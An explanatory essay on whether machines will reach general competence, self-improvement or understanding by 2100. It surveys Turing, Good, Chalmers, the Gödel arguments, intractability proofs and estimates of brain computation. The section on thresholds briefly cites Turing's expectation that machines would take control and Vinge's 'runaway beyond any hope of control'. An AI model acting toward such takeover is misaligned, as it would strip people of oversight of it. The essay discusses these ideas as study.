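# Will machine intelligence cross a fundamental threshold this century? The evidence from brains, machine learning and the study of minds

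## What would count as a fundamental threshold in machine intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do what people do with their minds, such as using language, solving problems and making plans. Since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, researchers have asked whether such machines will remain tools with narrow uses or eventually match human thought. Many of them describe that point as a threshold, but they mean different things by the word. Some mean a machine as capable as a person in every area. Others mean a machine that can improve machines without human help. An older, more philosophical meaning concerns whether a machine understands anything at all. Whether machines will cross the threshold by 2100 may depend on which meaning is used.

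### The machines in question

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit receives numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a new number that depends on the total. The units form layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Training sets the weights, which start out random. A procedure compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for many examples. Afterwards, the developers can read every weight but may still be unable to explain why the network answers as it does. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) expected this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he wrote that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely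 ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. It takes a passage and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Developers usually train the model further to answer questions, reason in steps and use tools such as a web browser. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks prediction is a special skill because it demands grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. The journalist George Musser reported this argument in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026.

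Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures speed in operations per second. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training text, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the weight should change. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 190 years for that, and 10,000 such chips at full speed would need about a week.

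A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, such as exam questions with known answers or programming problems with automatic tests. It lets people compare one system with another, or with human volunteers. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) raises two doubts about such scores. The first, which comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, is that a developer can get a high score by giving a system enough practice material, and the score then reveals little about how the system copes with anything new. The second is that benchmarks mostly pose well-specified problems, whereas people often show their intelligence best when goals conflict, information is partial and norms are unclear.

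### Three thresholds

A machine has general competence when it matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a parlour game, the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator errs as often as before. (Later in the paper he has the machine compete against a man, which is closer to what people now call the Turing test.) Because the messages are typed, the interrogator can't judge by looks, voice or strength but can ask about nearly any subject. Turing's sample exchanges include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The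 answer to the sum comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred, as a person's might be.

Turing's forecast was more modest than its reputation. He wrote that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. A machine could do that and still fail at most of what people do for a living. At the end of the paper, Turing states a broader aim, hoping that machines will "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He also granted that the game may be unfair to machines, since a man who posed as a machine would give himself away by slow arithmetic. Failing the game would therefore be only weak evidence against a machine's intelligence, even though passing would be substantial evidence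 for it.

The present name for this threshold, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), comes from Gubrud (1997), who warned in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that AGI could destabilise relations between armed states. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. He added that they need not copy the brain or be conscious. Gubrud prepared the paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, and few AI researchers noticed it. The term spread in the 2000s through Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ben Goertzel, one of a small group who wanted the field to return to its original ambition.

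The second threshold is self-improvement, the point at which machines advance machine intelligence at an accelerating pace without human researchers. The statistician Irving John Good gave the classic statement of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good foresaw an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a paper that Good wrote in 1959. Good's argument starts with a machine far more capable than any person, but the threshold could be lower, since a machine needs only the skills used in AI research.

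The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used it to mean a point beyond which existing models of the future no longer work, because minds greater than human ones drive events. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

The third threshold is understanding. In 1986 the mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota wondered "whether or when artificial intelligence will ever crash the barrier of ...". *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2020) explains that the phrase refers to a belief that people actually understand the situations they encounter, while even the most advanced AI systems do not yet have a humanlike grasp of the concepts people try to teach them. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre that held a workshop on Rota's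 question in 2018, said the gap lies in AI systems' internal representations, which do not capture the rich meanings that people bring to perception and language. Rota's essay, excerpted in *The Barrier of Meaning* (Durusau, 2014), starts from the difficulty of defining even the word "key" explicitly enough for a program. Observers could recognise the first two thresholds by the work machines did or by the pace of research, but a sceptic could accept that all of a machine's answers are right and still deny that it understood the questions.

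A machine could cross any one of these thresholds without crossing the others. A system that did the work of an average teacher, clerk or engineer, but cost more to run than their salaries, would have general competence. It would speed up AI research no more than a few extra engineers would, and it would meet Gubrud's definition whether or not it understood what its words meant. A system that wrote training code, ran experiments and designed chips could improve itself, with each version building a better successor faster than the last, yet lack general competence because it was hopeless at settling a quarrel between neighbours. A household robot could understand what keys, doors and strangers are in the way a four-year-old does, and be no more able than a four-year-old to run an office or a laboratory.

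The thresholds are logically separate but may still be connected in practice. Mitchell suggests that AI systems may be limited in generality and reliability because they lack understanding. If she is right, a machine will not reach general competence without acquiring some understanding.

### What makes a threshold fundamental

Some thresholds mark a change in kind, while others are convenient marks on a continuous scale. Steam at 101 degrees Celsius has to be handled differently from water at 99. A weather service may declare a heatwave at 31 degrees and not at 29, but the two days are much the same.

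Turing used a nuclear pile to illustrate how the first sort can arise from a smooth increase. He suggested that an idea entering most minds gives rise on average to less than one further idea, so the disturbance dies away, as it does when a stray neutron enters a small pile of nuclear fuel. In a pile above critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Let k be the average number of new ideas that each idea produces. If k is below 1, a single idea eventually leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) ideas, counting itself. That total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1 the total has no limit, even if k has risen smoothly. Turing asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" in this sense, but he did not claim to have shown that it could, and he described the passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief".

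People can reach a point of no return without a leap in machine ability. In a 1951 lecture quoted by Muehlhauser, Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long and at some stage to take control. Vinge likewise wrote of a runaway beyond any hope of control. But a country that handed its payments, hospitals and power grid to moderately capable machines, and let the human staff go, might also be unable to reverse the step.

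Self-improvement has the best claim to be fundamental in both of these stronger senses. General competence looks more like a point on a scale. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point." The 2023 proposal for "levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues, which Fletcher and Khan discuss, likewise treats AGI as a path with stages. Agüera y Arcas partly disagrees. He holds that mastery of language opens an unlimited range of tasks, so a change in kind occurred with the first large language models. Rota's word "barrier" implies a sharp divide between having understanding and lacking it, but children seem to learn meaning gradually, and a machine might do the same.

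### Why "human level" is not one point

To estimate when machines might reach the first threshold, we have to specify which people they must match, and at which tasks. Fletcher and Khan point out that the usual definitions could refer to the best human at each task, a random human, an average human or even humanity as a whole. The definitions also disagree about the tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) set a higher bar for what he called superintelligence.

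| Whose definition | Which tasks | What level |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, AGI | Essentially any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence | Usable in place of a person |
| OpenAI, AGI | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms humans |
| Google DeepMind, AGI | Most cognitive tasks | At least as capable as humans |
| Microsoft, on common usage of AGI | All tasks | Matches human performance |
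| Ben Mann of Anthropic, "transformative AI" | Half of all jobs, weighted by money | An employer hires it without knowing that it is a machine |
| Bostrom, superintelligence | Practically every field | Much smarter than the best human brains |

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, takes the objection further, arguing that "human" is not a fixed point of comparison because people differ in culture, schooling and access to tools. He also argues that people are not strictly general, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic and do well at what their surroundings have prepared them for. On his account, a claim of generality has no definite meaning unless it specifies the mix of tasks and the budget of computing, time and other resources. Once these are specified, one measure of a machine's generality is its average score on tasks drawn from that mix.

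Whether a machine outperforms a person can depend on the mix of tasks. In a hypothetical example, a machine scores 0.95 on well-specified tasks and 0.40 on open-ended ones, while a person scores 0.80 on both. If four in five tasks are well specified, the machine averages 0.84 and beats the person. If only three in five are, it averages 0.73 and loses, even though its scores on each kind of task are the same.

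Real machines are uneven in this way. Good thought machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy, and people in imagination (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. People's abilities do not line up on one scale either. In a published conversation, Rota and Sharp (1985) credited modern psychology with the realisation that intelligence is not a single faculty. By the time a machine matched people at its weakest ability, it would be far ahead of them at others, so there may never be a machine that is simply as intelligent as a person. Gubrud expected AI to bypass human equivalence for this reason.

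In 2007, Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided using humans as the standard by defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Their definition provides a scale, but there is no obvious place on it for a threshold.

The objection correctly rules out any exact date, but the question is still meaningful. Once the machine in the example also scores above 0.80 on open-ended tasks, it beats the person under every mix. "Human level" is better thought of as a range, from matching an ordinary adult on most cognitive tasks to matching the best people on all of them. Informed people can disagree for years about whether machines within that range have reached human level, as they have since OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived. They would have little left to disagree about once a machine passed the top of the range.

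### What "this century" adds

After 2026, 74 years of the century remain. The year 1952 is equally far in the past, and it came two years after Turing wrote in a paper that the Manchester computer could store about 165,000 binary digits.

Much of the public argument concerns the next five or ten years, including whether companies can keep paying for larger models and whether language models are the right method at all. Someone can be pessimistic about all of this and still expect machines to cross the threshold by 2100, perhaps by a method nobody has thought of yet. A confident "no" for the whole century requires either something that machines cannot do in principle or an obstacle that 74 years of work will not remove. Vinge allowed for both, writing that the singularity might never come if the philosophical critics of machine thought were right, or if single neurons compute far more than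 most researchers believed.

A long period does not guarantee a "yes" either, because extra time helps only with obstacles that more work can overcome. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The century had 35 years left when he wrote, and no one built one. Vinge's window has four years left.

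## Is there a proof that machines can or cannot match human intelligence?

If a principle of logic, mathematics or physics kept machines below the human level, another 74 years of work would not get them there. Several philosophers and scientists claim to have found such a principle. Others argue that machines can match people because the brain is a physical object and evolution made it without a plan. Nearly all of these arguments are about general competence.

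### Arguments from the brain and from evolution

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave two arguments that AI will reach human level, meaning at least the intelligence of an average person. He calls the first the emulation argument. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

1. The human brain is a machine.
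2. People will be able to emulate that machine before long.
3. An emulation of it would be a human-level AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, human-level AI will exist before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts follow laws and affect one another in lawful ways. The heart and the kidneys appear to be machines in this sense, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a lack of interest or a successful ban could do this. If researchers tried for centuries and never worked out how to emulate a brain, their failure would suggest that they had never had the ability, so it would not count as a defeater.

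Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. A critic who denies that the brain is a machine would probably have to hold that something non-physical intervenes in it and changes what people do. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this one. John Searle, known for the Chinese room thought experiment, and Ned Block reject the third premise because they think an emulation might behave like a person and still lack a mind. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, likewise holds that no computation can understand anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. He argues that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent. Measuring behaviour is reasonable for general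 competence, but it doesn't settle whether machines can cross the understanding threshold.

Of the three premises, the one about our ability to emulate the brain is the most open to challenge. Chalmers argues that we can simulate physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as we like, and he points to the steady progress of biology and computing. But even if such a simulation is possible in principle, it could need more measurements or more computation than anyone will ever manage.

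His evolutionary argument avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on copying a brain:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, human-level AI will exist before long.

Chalmers expects engineers to be much faster than evolution because, unlike evolution, they can plan ahead. A critic who accepts ordinary biology can still deny the second premise, perhaps by arguing that evolution needed a history too complex to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. Our own existence is poor evidence that little luck was needed, because creatures who wonder how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. The argument shows that matter can become intelligent without an intelligent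 designer, but it is much weaker evidence that people could make intelligent machines within a few centuries.

### Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument on the other side starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, called axioms, with fixed rules for deriving statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved.

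He did it by constructing a statement that amounts to "This system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved the statement, it could also check that proof and derive the opposite, that the statement is provable. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its opposite, so it cannot prove this one. Since that is what the statement claims, the statement is true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from this that minds are not machines. His argument has four steps:

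1. Every machine that works by definite rules corresponds to a formal system, because we can write down its built-in assumptions as axioms and its operations as rules.
2. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce its own Gödel statement as true.
3. A human mind can see that the statement is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

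A critic can respond by adding the missing statement to the machine as a new axiom. Lucas replies that the enlarged machine is a different system with its own Gödel statement, and that the same holds for a machine with a rule for adding such statements forever. Turing had already objected that a person can beat only one machine at a time. Lucas answers that he only has to beat the machine that someone proposes as a model of the mind.

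The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if the argument succeeds, the human mind is not a computer, and nobody could build a machine with all of a person's cognitive abilities.

The standard reply targets the third step. People can prove only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel statement is true, and a machine with enough arithmetic can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, a person must also know that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If a mathematician's abilities did correspond to some formal system, it would be vast, nobody would have read its rules, and the mathematician could not prove it consistent,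 so the mathematician would be no better placed than the machine. A well-known human counterpart to the Gödel statement is "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, and Lucas contradicts himself if he agrees, but nobody would conclude that he is less intelligent than his readers.

Lucas knew of this objection from the logician Hartley Rogers. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had also suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem does not apply. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people withdraw once they notice them. He added that an inconsistent system could prove any statement, while sane people are not willing to assert just anything. He also thought that a mind could have good informal reasons to trust its own consistency. These are fair points about how people behave, but a habit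 of correcting contradictions doesn't show that none remain. Lucas mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense and turned out to be inconsistent. And if a person can rely on informal reasons, it is unclear why a machine could not.

Even a sound version of the argument would hardly limit machines' general competence. Lucas admits that the question the machine fails, whether its own Gödel statement is true, is "niggling", and he expects machines to outdo people at many other things. He also allows that people might one day build something so complicated that it answered Gödel questions correctly, though he would call it a mind and no longer a machine in his sense of the word. Penrose, as Chalmers points out, thinks the brain is a mechanical system that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If so, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes.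 A 1962 reply to Lucas, also called *Minds, Machines and Godel*, took no position on whether minds are machines but doubted that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the matter.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith base their case on the limits of mathematical modelling. They made it at length in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), and Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate it and answer objections. In outline, it runs as follows:

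1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, a living person in natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. So no computer will ever reproduce human intelligence.

A complex system here is one whose parts depend on one another, whose behaviour changes with context, which never settles into equilibrium, and which has no stable set of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and accept that the brain is physical, but they reject the emulation argument because they think we could never obtain the model. They estimate that an exact simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

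The formal part of their case uses ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Average wealth across all gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But the wealth of a gambler who wins as often as he loses shrinks by about 5 per cent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If every gambler starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while the typical gambler has about 50 pence. The average is therefore a very poor guide to what is likely to happen to any one gambler.

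Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples. Low error on those examples guarantees low error on new ones only if the new ones come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up just as often. Human life keeps producing situations that no earlier sample covered, so they conclude that the guarantee never holds.

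But a system can succeed without a guarantee that it will. A doctor who trained before 2019 had no statistical guarantee about patients with covid, and could still treat many of them sensibly. Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains respond well to new situations without preparation, which is what they call intelligence. So at least one physical system can do this, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model of brains or of the future. They still need a reason why no computer could do the same. Their claim that nobody can write down a model of the brain isn't such a reason, because the developers of a neural network don't write down the solution either. They use training to find the weights. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that training will ever find good enough ones, but that is a prediction about how well learning will work, which experiments can test.

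They also object that an exact simulation of one brain would follow only a single path and would not predict an open environment. That is true, but people can't predict one either. An emulated brain would only have to respond to events as a person might, just as a weather model can produce realistic Atlantic storms without being able to forecast the rain in Leeds on a particular day three months ahead.

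Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they criticise the mathematics that optimists rely on. Optimists sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough neural network can match any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. Training may never find them, and the theorem assumes that the function to be matched is fixed. Optimists also appeal to the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 proposal, known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This would support Chalmers's claim about simulation, but it is an unproved conjecture about physics.

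They predict that machines will not cope with sequences of words absent from their training material. They argue that many benchmark scores are inflated because test questions leaked into the training data. But they concede that models still achieve lower but measurable results on tests designed to prevent this, and that flawed benchmarks do not confirm their thesis. This partial success is compatible with machines handling novelty worse than people do, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that they cannot handle it at all.

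### Is learning to be human-like intractable?

Some critics accept that a human-like program exists but deny that anyone could find it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that thought is a form of computation but claim to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is computationally intractable.

A problem is intractable in this sense if no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, n. A method that takes n³ steps and one that takes 2ⁿ steps both need about a thousand steps at n = 10. At n = 100, the first needs a million steps, which a chip running at 10¹⁵ steps per second finishes in a billionth of a second. The second would take the same chip about 40 million years. The proof shows that the learning problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every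 problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems.

The learning problem involves an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. The examples contain no errors or bias, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find, with a reasonable probability, a program A of limited length that satisfies

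Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set a person might show in situation s, and n is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program would have to succeed only 1.01 per cent of the time.

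Van Rooij and colleagues show that even this is intractable by using a puzzle that computer scientists already know to be hard. The solver receives strings of digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must say whether a short, efficient program predicts every label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times and test the resulting programs on fresh strings. If the best program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and otherwise it would not. This would solve the puzzle quickly, so no fast learning method can exist.

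Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys" and expect rigorous tests to show that these systems behave very differently from humans.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They describe D as the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but their proof lets D be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which was already known, but not that the human distribution is one of the hard ones. Some distributions are hard to learn because, for instance, they involve a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles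 its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result. But human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language.

Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the problem. If we replace human-like behaviour with the labelling of ImageNet pictures, every step of the proof stays the same, and the proof would show that learning to label them is intractable. Yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same proof would also make it intractable to learn the trivial task of telling whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

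A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method better at some patterns than others. Convolutional networks, for example, are especially easy to train on natural images. One could try to avoid these demands by arguing that people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, including encryption, whose results an observer could not learn to predict. Guerzhoy replies that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the person's intermediate steps. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody could predict the encrypted message, but that is not an interesting test of intelligence.

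His objection shows that the proof of intractability fails. He does not claim that learning human-like behaviour is tractable, and that question remains open. Even a repaired proof would apply only to learners that work solely from samples of behaviour, so it would not cover someone trying to emulate a brain, who could examine the brain itself.

### From possibility to a date

Without a sound proof of impossibility, a confident "no" for this century has to rest on practical obstacles. But the arguments for possibility don't provide a date either. Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Both estimates reflect the field's long record of over-optimistic predictions and his judgement that the main bottleneck was finding the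 right algorithms. They don't follow from his premises. The philosopher Prinz (2013) adds that the likelihood of Chalmers's conclusion depends on how likely defeaters are, such as a war or a ban, and an argument from principle can't establish that.

A rough calculation shows that a forecast of human-level machines this century can depend far more on how much work the forecaster thinks is left than on a small doubt about whether such machines are possible. Suppose someone is certain that they are possible and expects the first one within 500 years, with every year equally likely. That person should give about a 15 per cent chance to a date before the end of 2100. Someone who makes the same assumptions but expects it within 150 years should give about 49 per cent. If both allow a one-in-ten chance that some undiscovered principle rules such machines out, their figures fall only to about 13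 and 44 per cent.

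## How much computation does a brain perform, and do computers match it?

Hardware is part of the work that remains, and it is easier to measure than the rest. If the fastest computers were still a million times slower than a brain, we would have good reason to expect a long wait. Neurons do not do arithmetic, so nobody can measure a brain's speed directly. Researchers estimate how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to do what a brain does, and their estimates range from about 10¹³ to more than 10²¹.

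### Counting spikes

A neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites. If its voltage rises far enough, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a longer fibre to other neurons. At each junction with another neuron, called a synapse, the spike raises or lowers that neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, turned this picture into a calculation after consulting more than 30 experts:

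FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total. Carlsmith assumes that neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 times a second, because the brain doesn't have enough energy for the rate of about 100 that many older estimates assumed. One study he uses found that an average of only 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 a second would take more than the whole body does.

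In the simplest model, each spike arriving at a synapse takes one FLOP, which adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP also covers the rise and fall of the current at the synapse over about 20 milliseconds, with a margin for whatever else the simple model leaves out.

- Low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- High end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

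Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. These are the personal judgements of a philosopher by training, and neuroscientists have no agreed answer. He warns that the experts he spoke to may have favoured low figures. He also assumes that little extra computation is needed for learning or for the chemical signals that spread between cells without a synapse.

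The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a similar figure without counting synapses. He estimated that a computer would need about 10⁹ calculations a second to do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and multiplied by 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. This method is useful because we know roughly what the retina does, but much less about what the rest of the brain does. Carlsmith gives the estimate less weight because the retina may not be typical. He also notes that newer network models of retinal cells imply higher numbers.

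### How complicated is one neuron?

In 2015 the computer scientist Tim Dettmers put the brain's computation at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure. Most of the gap comes from their different assumptions about dendrites. In the simple model, dendrites are cables that carry signals to the cell body, where the neuron adds them up. Real dendrites can also produce small spikes, which strengthen or block signals on neighbouring branches. Dettmers therefore treated each neuron as a small convolutional network, the kind engineers use to recognise images. Most of his total comes from the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where some cells have about 100,000 synapses each. He regarded the result as a lower bound because it leaves out the proteins and genes that also change how a neuron responds.

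An experiment five years later gave this view some support. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) investigated how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They fed random patterns of input to a detailed computer model of a neuron from a rat's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the simulated neuron would fire.

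They first tried the method on a textbook neuron that only adds up its inputs, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough to reproduce it. The detailed neuron was much harder, and the only design that worked well had seven layers with 128 channels each. It explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in the neuron's voltage and predicted its spikes accurately. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own centre in Jerusalem, puts the equivalent at 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons.

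The model neuron was hard to imitate mainly because of its NMDA receptors. Their effect lasts for tens of milliseconds and depends on the voltage that nearby synapses have produced, so two signals that arrive close together on the same branch can have an effect quite different from their sum. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer could imitate it.

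Carlsmith calculated that the large network does about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Using one such network for each of 10¹¹ neurons would require 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, close to Dettmers's figure. The spike-counting method, by contrast, gives between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron.

There are good reasons to think 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is too high. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that someone might find a smaller network, and *The ELM Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes one. Its artificial neuron has several internal memories that fade at different speeds. A version with thousands of adjustable weights matched the same data as the earlier network, which had millions. If we suppose 10,000 weights per neuron, each used once a millisecond for one multiplication and one addition, the whole brain comes to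 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is a thousand times lower but still 20 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

The shape of dendrites also limits how much computation they can add, because a branching tree can't have more branch points than inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a threshold that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply a threshold before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. But he notes that if a computer has to update every branch each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, the computation required could still be 100 or 1,000 times what he allows for spikes alone.

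The brain's energy use gives an independent check on estimates of its computation. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. (Anders Sandberg's published limit, which Carlsmith discusses, is about twice as high because he used a lower energy per bit.) A brain performing 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s could therefore erase only three or four bits per operation. That is hard to believe, because synapses and cells use at least 100,000 times the minimum energy, according to one estimate.

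A network that imitates a neuron may do much more arithmetic than the neuron's job requires. Carlsmith compares this to forecasting a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer even though nobody could use a hurricane as one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this possibility by training a real cortical neuron to do something their network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates.

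### Brains and chips

Nvidia's B200, a chip that AI companies have used widely since 2025, has a peak speed of about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly twice Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. Matching the top of his range would take about 45 B200s, and matching the highest estimate, 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, would take about 900,000. The cluster that xAI opened in Memphis in 2024 started with 100,000 chips of the previous generation, with a combined peak of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is the raw speed of 100,000 brains by Carlsmith's central estimate, or a twentieth of one brain by the highest estimate.

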